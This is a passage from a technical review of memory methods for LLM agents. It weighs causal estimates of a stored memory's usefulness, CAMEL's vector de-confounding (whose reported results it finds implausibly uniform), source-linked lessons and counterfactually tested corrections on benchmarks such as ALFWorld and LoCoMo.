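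The definition of the second factor keeps the number of memories in the context fixed, so adding m pushes out the lowest-ranked memory, and removing m lets in the next one on the list. If reading m raises the success rate by 30 points and the search returns m one time in ten, storing m raises the overall success rate by 3 points.

Storing a memory has no benefit if the search never returns it, however useful it would be to read. Estimating its effect by adding it to the store and removing it therefore gives zero, the same as for a useless memory. Measuring the effect of reading it requires what statisticians call positivity, which means that every memory must have some chance of appearing in the context. Behnam and Wang's formal assumption requires only this, but the comparison also needs cases in which the memory is absent.

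Deleting stored memories at random doesn't solve this. Suppose the context has six slots for memories, a memory ranks 23rd, and the program drops each stored memory with a probability of 10%. The memory enters the context only if the program drops at least 17 of the 22 ranked above it, and the chance of that is far less than one in a billion.

Their remedy is the reserved slots, which give every memory in a chosen pool a known chance of appearing in the context. In the earlier example, with 90 steps, two reserved slots and 32 memories, each memory appears at random five or six times. The general estimator weights each result by one over the probability of its condition. Because the program fixes the number of appearances n in advance, the weights cancel, leaving the average result with the memory minus the average without it. The estimate has this standard error:

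standard error = √(σ₁²/n + σ₀²/(T − n))

T is the number of steps, and σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the results with and without m. If the results are successes and failures in about equal numbers, the standard error is 0.21 for a memory that appears in six of 90 steps. The memory would have to change the success rate by about 42 points to reach two standard errors. Detecting a 10-point effect at the same threshold would take about 1,700 steps.

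### How well the random slots worked

Behnam and Wang tested this on questions about long conversations. The search never returned 54% of the memories needed to answer the questions in LongMemEval, a benchmark of chat histories averaging 487 turns, and 67% of those needed in LoCoMo. A deployed system, Mem0, missed 28%, but it returned 20 memories per search instead of six.

One LongMemEval question asks which streaming service the user started using most recently. A remark about a free trial of Disney+ ranked 23rd of 458 memories. Randomly deleting stored memories never changed the context, so the estimated effect over 90 runs was exactly zero. When the remark appeared in the context at random six times, the estimated effect was +0.70, with a standard error of 0.33.

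Across 30 such questions, the random slots raised discrimination, the chance that a needed memory gets a higher estimate than an unneeded one, from 0.54 to 0.66. Guessing would score 0.5. The improvement came from memories that the search rarely or never returned. For memories it returned at least 80% of the time, the two methods scored 0.658 and 0.655.

Even perfect estimates might not reach 1 on this measure, because a memory needed for the answer can do harm by itself. One question was about the total hours a user spent gaming. A memory of 10 hours spent on one game is part of the sum, but its estimated effect was −0.26 because the model tended to give that partial figure as the answer.

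The random slots displace memories that the search would have chosen. The average answer score fell from 0.223 to 0.197, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the loss came from two questions that already scored well with the ordinary search.

The choice of pool is a bigger limitation. Behnam and Wang put all the needed memories into it, along with the 20 highest-ranked others and 10 chosen at random. A deployed agent wouldn't know which memories are needed, and the practical selection rules they tried found almost none of them. If the pool were the whole store of 487 memories, it would take over 1,200 steps for each memory to appear five times. In LongMemEval, all those steps would be repeated attempts at the same question, which few agents have reason to make.

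Memories at the top of the ranking cause the opposite problem. A remark about newborn twins ranked third of 494, so the search returned it in all 90 runs, leaving no runs without it for comparison. The program could measure such memories when it forced them out of a reserved slot, but this raised discrimination only from 0.664 to 0.671. The deletion rule also removed 10 needed memories instead of 6, because the estimates for some newly measured memories were wrong.

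### Why the estimates don't show what to delete

A program has to choose which memories to delete before the next query arrives, but a memory's effect depends on the query. In LoCoMo, which has about 30 questions per conversation, 77 of 109 needed memories were needed for only one question. For such a memory, averaging over the questions mixes one large effect with about 29 that are close to zero. When Behnam and Wang estimated effects on a single question, discrimination for that question was 0.78, compared with 0.58 when they pooled the questions. To get 0.78, they had to fill all six slots at random, without using search.

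They then checked whether estimates from half of the questions predicted a memory's contribution to the other half. No method of combining the estimates correlated above about 0.1 with the actual contribution, whereas labels showing which memories each question needed reached 0.29. Taking a memory's highest estimate over all questions avoids the averaging problem, but almost every memory then seems to help with some question, so the program deletes nothing.

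Simple rules were better than estimated effects for choosing which memories to delete. A program that chose by estimated effect picked needed memories at 68% of the rate expected by chance. Choosing the least-accessed memories instead gave a figure of at most 11%. This is surprising because the search missed more than half of the needed memories, but Behnam and Wang report that needed memories were accessed nearly twice as many times as typical ones. They present their method as a way to measure a memory's usefulness for a given query and do not claim that it can be used to decide which memories to keep.

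### Adding and removing one memory at a time

A program can also test a memory directly by running the agent with and without it. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) does this before each answer, using a method called Causal Memory Intervention. The model answers the question with no memory, with one candidate memory, and with an altered copy of that memory. The program keeps the memory if it improves the score and the altered copy does not score higher than the original.

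Srivastava intends the second condition to reject memories whose benefit is fragile, but a memory whose benefit vanishes after a small change passes easily, because the original then scores higher than the changed copy.

Scoring the trial answers requires knowing the correct answer, which an agent doesn't have when it needs to answer. The tested version also filtered out memories labeled as harmful, so it predictably selected none of the 54 harmful memories, whereas an ordinary similarity search selected 53. Even with this help, its average answer score over 87 LoCoMo questions was 0.846, barely above the similarity search's 0.839.

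In the trials, useful memories had an average effect of +0.307 and harmful ones only −0.033, but the second figure may understate the harm. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) points out that a memory can do harm only where the model would have been right without it, and without memory the model succeeded on just 3 of Srivastava's 87 questions. The effect can also depend on details of the test. In the same paper, labels of "helped", "unchanged" or "hurt" agreed only moderately when the memory was moved within the context or given to another model.

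*MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs its trials in advance, so it doesn't need the answer at run time. It restores an ALFWorld game to an earlier state and has the agent choose its next command twice, once with and once without one item from its history, such as an earlier observation or a failed command. Everything else in the context stays the same, so difficulty and co-retrieval cannot confound the comparison. A small statistical model then learns to predict an item's effect from features such as its age and its overlap with the rest of the context. During new games, the program uses these predictions to choose what goes into the context.

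| Method | What it varies | What it must have in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Worth | nothing | the results of past tasks |
| Causal Memory Policy | which memories fill the reserved slots | scored results, and a pool that contains the memories that matter |
| Causal Memory Intervention | one memory, before each answer | the correct answer, and in the tests also labels for harmful memories |
| MemCredit | one item, from a restored game state | training games that it can reset, and a score for each command |

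In 86.9% of 1,041 trials, the item made no difference to the score. This is partly because Guo and colleagues give a command +1 if it wins the game at once, −1 if it is invalid or repeats a failed command, and 0 otherwise. An item that tells the agent where the tomato is may save it ten steps and still get no credit. Items therefore get credit mainly for keeping the agent from making an obvious mistake. The average effect was 0.176 after a failure and 0.029 at other times. The effect had almost no correlation with the item's similarity to the current situation (−0.01).

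With 500 tokens of history, MemCredit solved 86.57% of 134 unseen games, compared with 65.67% for a keyword search. This gain is much larger than the variation between identical runs, which can reach three points. MemCredit's lead over MemArbiter, a system that chooses memories by fixed rules, is only five games. Its predictions correlate weakly with the measured effects, with a rank correlation of 0.22. Guo and colleagues also trained a predictor on shuffled effects, which had a correlation of 0.05, but they don't report how many games an agent solves with it. That result would show how much of the gain comes from measuring effects rather than from other parts of the system.

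## Can changing how memories are stored and ranked remove the false links?

*The Trap of Trajectory* proposes a remedy called CAMEL, which changes the vectors that the search compares, the rule for what to store, and the order in which the agent reads the retrieved entries. An entry here is a short note such as "took tomato 1", and one attempt usually produces several. CAMEL does not change the text of the memories, use information about whether an attempt succeeded, or make extra calls to the language model. It also does not require many scored tasks or games that the program can reset, one of which is needed to measure a memory's effect.

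CAMEL has four operations:

1. **Subtract.** The program divides each attempt into steps, on the assumption that the agent's situation stays the same within a step. Before it stores a new entry's vector, it subtracts the average of the earlier entries in that step.
2. **Store what is new.** It keeps the resulting vector unless a stored vector already points in exactly the same direction. Success plays no part.
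3. **Find suspicious directions.** It looks for directions in the vector space along which entries from different steps differ a lot but entries from the same step differ little.
4. **Re-rank.** After a search, it measures how far each retrieved entry extends along each suspicious direction, takes the median of these distances, and puts the entries with the lowest medians first.

| Operation | Pattern it targets |
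|---|---|
| Subtract the step's average | explicit and unmeasured confounding, if the shared cause is constant within a step |
| Store by novelty | collider bias from storing only successes |
| Find directions and re-rank | confounding by causes that change between steps, and some filters in the search |

### Subtracting what a step's entries share

The subtraction assumes that each vector is a sum:

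h = causal part + context part + noise

The paper derives this from a first-order approximation of the text encoder, in which a change of context shifts every vector by about the same amount, regardless of the entry's content. The approximation is good for small changes, but switching from a heating task to a cooling task may not be a small change. The derivation also justifies only a split into a content part and a context part. The content part is "causal" only by definition, because the derivation doesn't involve the right action or success. For example, a note that an apple lay next to the tomato is content but has no bearing on the task.

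In a small example, the first number in an entry's vector measures how strongly the entry is about cooling, and the second represents some detail. One step produces the entries (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, 2).

| Entry | Average of earlier entries | Stored vector | Entry minus the whole step's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | (0, 0) | (4, 1) | (0, 0.33) |
| (4, −1) | (4, 1) | (0, −2) | (0, −1.67) |
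| (4, 2) | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 1.33) |

The first entry keeps all of its context, while the second and third lose theirs, because the program starts each average at zero and never corrects an entry afterward. The paper proves that subtraction removes the shared part exactly, but the proof applies to the last column, and CAMEL stores the third column.

This changes how the search ranks entries. For a query about cooling, (1, 0), each entry is scored by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. The three original cooling entries all score 4, but their stored versions score 4, 0 and 0. If a heating step produced (1, 2) and (1, −1), CAMEL would store them as (1, 2) and (0, −3). The first heating entry would score 1 and outrank two of the three cooling entries, only because it came first in its step.

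It is also unclear how many entries a step has. According to the paper's main text, a step ends whenever the agent reads from or writes to memory. Taken literally, this means each step contains at most one entry, so the average is always zero and CAMEL subtracts nothing. In the paper's tomato example, however, a step lasts until the agent moves somewhere else, so it can contain several entries. Subtracting the average of all its entries after the step ends would treat them alike, but if a step had only one entry, that entry would become a vector of zeros.

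### What is left for the second stage?

To find suspicious directions, the program compares two variances for each direction v:

ratio(v) = (variance of the step averages along v) / (variance within steps along v)

It keeps the directions with the highest ratios, typically 16 at most. The paper says this complements the subtraction, because the subtraction handles causes that are constant within a step and the ratio catches causes that change between steps. But the task type fits both descriptions, since it is constant within each step and differs between steps of different tasks, and subtracting each step's average removes it. If the subtraction worked perfectly, every step would average zero and no direction would vary between steps, so the second stage seems mostly to remove what the first misses. In the example, the stored vectors average (1.33, 0.33), and the context in that average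 comes entirely from the first entry.

The re-ranking has a sensible motive. If an entry is truly relevant, nudging the query in an irrelevant direction should not change its rank. With the same scoring as before, a nudge of size δ along v changes the entry's score by

score(q + δv, h) − score(q, h) = δ (v · h)

The stability score no longer depends on the query q, so each entry has the same score for every task. Once the search has picked its ten entries, their relevance to the current task no longer affects their order.

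The re-ranking doesn't remove any entries either. The agent still reads all ten, so this stage can help only if earlier entries influence the model more. Giving the agent the same ten entries in random order would show how much the order matters, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

### Does a score of zero prove that a memory is causal?

The stability score is the median of an entry's absolute projections on the suspicious directions. The paper wrongly claims that a score of zero means the entry has no component along any of them, and so lies in the "causal subspace". An entry with projections of 0.9, 0 and 0 has a median of zero. With 16 directions, an entry can have large projections on seven of them and still score zero.

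The paper uses the median rather than the mean because one dominant direction could raise every entry's mean score and hide the differences between entries. However, a single strong confounder, such as the task type, might well appear as one dominant direction, and the median would then miss the confounder that the test is meant to detect. The largest projection, 0.9 in this example, would reveal it.

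Even an entry whose projections are all zero may not be causal. If a third entry of (4, 0) arrived in the step above, when the average was (4, 0), CAMEL would store it as (0, 0). This vector gets a perfect stability score and is identical to the one stored for any other entry that matches its step's average. The program picks its directions without using outcomes, so a useless detail that varies between entries within a step counts as causal by definition, and more data would not correct that.

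### Is the shared context irrelevant?

In the kitchen example, the task type is a confounder, but it is also the most useful thing to know about the task. Back-door adjustment uses the task type, while CAMEL is meant to remove it from the vectors.

This could make the agent less accurate, as in the earlier example of an agent that always goes to the appliance in its record. If the vectors contained no trace of the task type, the search would retrieve a record of the same type only by chance, and the agent would be right half the time instead of nine times in ten. The false link would be gone from the retrieved records, since a mention of the microwave would no longer predict anything.

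A more careful agent would lose less. The text of an entry still includes "fridge" or "microwave", so the agent could skip entries that don't fit its task, though fewer of its ten would then be useful. Some context also usually survives, for instance in the first entry of each step. Deleting context makes most sense when it is irrelevant, such as the kitchen number. The variance ratio doesn't distinguish irrelevant context from the task type, because both are constant within a step.

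### CAMEL's reported results

*The Trap of Trajectory* compares CAMEL with three existing methods, adapted to agent memory:

- **IPW**, or inverse propensity weighting, gives less weight to entries with combinations that occur very often.
- **JTT**, or Just Train Twice, looks for examples affected by a spurious correlation and trains the model again with more weight on them.
- **DeCoT** replaces named things in the text, so that the model can't lean on a familiar name.

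These are the results for A-MEM on ALFWorld with Llama 4 Maverick, in percent. The last two rows are ablations, in which the researchers weakened one part of CAMEL.

| Method | Accuracy | Explicit confounding | Unmeasured confounding | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM alone | 58.4 | 31.7 | 48.3 | 24.9 |
| with IPW | 54.1 | 39.3 | 50.7 | 22.6 |
| with JTT | 63.7 | 25.4 | 42.6 | 15.8 |
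| with DeCoT | 59.8 | 28.5 | 44.1 | 14.3 |
| with CAMEL | 66.0 | 12.7 | 29.0 | 6.5 |
| CAMEL, subtracting half the average | 64.7 | 17.1 | 36.8 | 10.4 |
| CAMEL, with ordinary directions of high variance | 64.2 | 14.8 | 41.2 | 8.7 |

On these figures, CAMEL beats all three baselines on every measure. Choosing the directions by overall variance, ignoring steps, loses most of the improvement in unmeasured confounding. According to the paper, leaving out the subtraction mainly hurts explicit confounding, and leaving out the re-ranking mainly hurts unmeasured confounding. No ablation tests the novelty rule, although it is supposed to be the main defence against collider bias. Attacks designed with knowledge of the method reduce its benefit.

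There is a much bigger problem with these results. The paper reports CAMEL's effect for three models, four memory systems and four data sets, which makes 48 combinations. Subtracting the scores without CAMEL from the scores with it gives almost the same numbers every time:

| Measure | Usual change with CAMEL, in points | Combinations with exactly this change |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +7.6 | 43 of 48 |
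| Explicit confounding | −19.0 | 44 of 48 |
| Unmeasured confounding | −19.3 | 48 of 48 |
| Collider bias | −18.4 | 47 of 48 |

The ratio for unmeasured confounding falls by exactly 19.3 points whether the agent is shopping, cooling a tomato or answering questions about a conversation, and whether the ratio starts at 29.4% or 88.2%. All ten exceptions occur with Llama, and each differs from the usual change by a whole number of points. The three baselines don't show this pattern.

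Separate experiments rarely agree this closely. Even if CAMEL's true effect were the same everywhere, two estimates with standard errors of two points each would agree to the first decimal only about once in 70 tries. The paper averages each result over six runs, and these runs often differ by several points. For CAMEL's accuracy of 66.0%, the standard deviation is 7.1 points in one table and 1.3 in another. The constant effect is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of hidden causes in WebShop, such as a seller's marketing budget, as the hardest cases for CAMEL, because the ratio falls by 19.3 points there too.

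The paper doesn't explain the pattern. Until it does, or someone repeats the runs with the released code, these tables and the ablations that use the same scores as their reference are not usable evidence that CAMEL works. A repeat should record how often the search returns a planted entry with and without CAMEL. If CAMEL works as described, much of its benefit should come from returning fewer planted entries, because it doesn't change the entries' content.

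### Is it wise to store everything that is new?

We can judge the novelty rule without those tables. In a vector memory, the rule discards a new entry only if its cosine similarity with a stored entry is 1, up to rounding error. With vectors of several hundred numbers, that almost never happens unless the agent writes the same note twice, so in practice the rule stores nearly everything.

The version for graph memories instead stores a new node only if it would link to a node from another session. An empty memory has no other sessions, so read literally, the rule would never store anything. Once a memory exists, the rule also discards any node unlike those seen before, which is the opposite of selecting for novelty.

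Storing records regardless of success removes the causal arrow from outcome to storage. It also admits failures, which can lower the agent's success rate because a good search for similar cases then mostly finds old mistakes. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, AgentDriver had high success with closely matching records under strict selection, but much lower success under looser rules, even when the match was close.

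Removing the arrow may not be worth this drawback, since storing only successes doesn't create collider bias by itself, and a storage rule can't correct a search that is biased toward short runs. For search filters that apply to every step alike, the paper proposes fetching extra entries from the unfiltered memory before re-ranking. This is the most convincing part of the design, because removing a filter also removes any link the filter created. Fetching the extra entries doesn't depend on the vector calculations.

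Stored failures don't have to spread errors, though. Xiong and colleagues' agents treated stored outputs as examples to imitate, including the wrong ones. If a record is labelled as a failure, the agent can use it as a warning instead. A developer could log all attempts, give agents only the verified ones as examples, and use the rest to check whether a cue is really associated with success. The next question is how well agents learn from labelled failures.

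### Lessons that keep their evidence

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, which the mistaken rule about the lit lamp comes from, tests one way of using failures. Its system, WikiTrace, stores up to three short lessons from each past run. Each lesson links to a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and to the complete trajectory. The agent starts each task with all the lessons in its context. It is instructed to open a lesson's source when the lesson lacks detail, contradicts another or comes from a failed run, or when an action fails.

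This could have helped the agent with the lamp rule find its mistake, because the source trajectory contradicts the rule. In a Minecraft crafting game, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that a second lesson recommended. The agent opened the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked and completed its task. An agent with the same lessons but no sources followed the wrong lesson and failed.

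The researchers tested the system on eight sets of tasks from five benchmarks, including ALFWorld, mainly with DeepSeek V4 Flash. They first ran each task three times without memory and took the majority result. Then they counted how often an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved without one:

| Agent | Average score | Failures on tasks solved without memory |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% (in a second set of runs) |
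| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons with their sources | 90.2 | 4.5% |

An agent that tries again without memory fails 9.7% of the tasks it solved before, so a failure with memory isn't necessarily caused by the memory. Both kinds of lessons prevented more of these failures than they caused. On ALFWorld, the agents with linked lessons failed an average of 1.7 of the 225 tasks solved without memory, and the agents with lessons alone failed 5.

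The advantage of linked lessons may not come entirely from reading the sources. The agents with lessons alone had neither source files nor an instruction to check anything. Even in runs where the WikiTrace agent never opened a source, it scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than the agent with lessons alone on the same tasks, depending on the benchmark and difficulty. It also reported using fewer lessons in those runs, so perhaps being told to check made it more selective about lessons. A third group with the instruction but no files would separate the two effects.

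The evidence for learning from failed runs is fairly encouraging. In the crafting game and ScienceWorld, lessons from failed runs alone led to higher scores than lessons from successful runs alone, and using both was best. But lessons from failed runs alone did the most damage when the agent couldn't check them against their sources. In the crafting game, agents with these lessons but not the sources failed 9.3% of the tasks they had solved without memory, compared with 7.1% for agents that had both. The difference was smaller in ScienceWorld, at 9.4% without the sources and 8.9% with them.

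The same study gives a rough idea of how often ordinary lessons do harm when nobody has planted anything. It collected 355 runs in which an agent with one of five kinds of memory failed a task that it had solved in all three runs without memory. An LLM judge compared the two runs in each case and traced 184 of the failures to a lesson or other memory item that the agent had followed:

- 70 items were wrong;
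- 41 were sound, but the agent used them outside their scope;
- 45 applied to the task, but the agent misused them;
- in 28 cases, the agent followed a sound item when memory held a better one.

The 184 failures make up about 1.5% of the 12,315 test runs with memory. This figure excludes tasks that the agent solved only some of the time, where memory may do more harm. It includes mistaken lessons of every kind, only some of which would be spurious correlations.

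### Corrections tested before they are stored

A link to the source shows what happened in one run, but not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) describes a memory system that tests alternative actions. After an action fails, a language model proposes up to four small changes to it. The system returns to the state before the action, tries each change and checks the result with a test suite, a proof checker, a database or a solver. It stores a change only if the result improves.

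In one of their examples, the agent had to query a database for people aged at least 18 and wrote "age > 18", which leaves out people who are exactly 18. Running the query with "age >= 18" on the same database gives the correct result. The stored record contains both versions, the results of the checks, and a condition that the correction be used only if the request includes the boundary value. In a later task, the search returns up to three records whose conditions fit, and a small trained network picks one or none.

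This is an intervention on the action with the state held fixed, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the improvement.

Pu and colleagues compared runs with and without memory on 120 tasks in each of five domains. A rescued task failed without memory and succeeded with it, while a broken task did the reverse. The table shows the number of rescued tasks minus the number of broken tasks for COUNTERMEM and for ReasoningBank, which stores strategies a model has drawn from past attempts.

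| Domain | ReasoningBank | COUNTERMEM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +5 | +25 |
| Coding | +4 | +15 |
| Database queries | +4 | +31 |
| Formal verification of programs | −5 | +6 |
| Logic puzzles for SAT solvers | +5 | +17 |
| Total, out of 600 | +13 | +94 |

The +94 is a gain of nearly 16 percentage points, far too large to be chance. The result for formal verification is less certain, because COUNTERMEM rescued 17 tasks and broke 11, and 28 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. Some of the 11 probably broke by chance, as some tasks do when an agent without memory retries them, but the study did not repeat its runs without memory, so the number is unknown.

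Testing proposed changes and storing them both seem to matter. In a separate comparison across four domains with the open model gpt-oss-120b, COUNTERMEM raised a ReAct agent's average score by 18.5 points. Storing the changes without testing them raised it by 5.2 points, and testing them during the current task without storing them raised it by 7.1 points.

A correction that worked in one situation can do harm in another. Pu and colleagues took corrections that had all worked in their original situations and shuffled the records, so that agents received corrections meant for other situations. With the shuffled records, the ReAct agent did 1.1 points worse than with no records.

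They also removed the conditions from the records and the search. The share of record uses that did harm rose from 4.2% to 6.1% in ordinary tasks, and from 11.8% to 34.2% in look-alike tasks, such as a query for people strictly over 18. The second comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the conditions, because the researchers kept a look-alike task only if their check confirmed that the stored condition didn't hold. Still, it is direct evidence against treating context as noise, since context such as the word "least" in a request determines whether the correction is right.

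COUNTERMEM needs a state it can copy or reset and a reliable check of the result, which a simulator like ALFWorld could provide. But it would miss most of the false links in the household examples, because it looks for alternatives only after an action fails. A needless trip to the fridge doesn't fail, and neither does exploring in a spiral. To catch these false links, COUNTERMEM would have to go back to successful runs, leave out the trip or change the way of exploring, and let the agent carry on from there. If the agent succeeded just as often without the trip, the memory could record that too.
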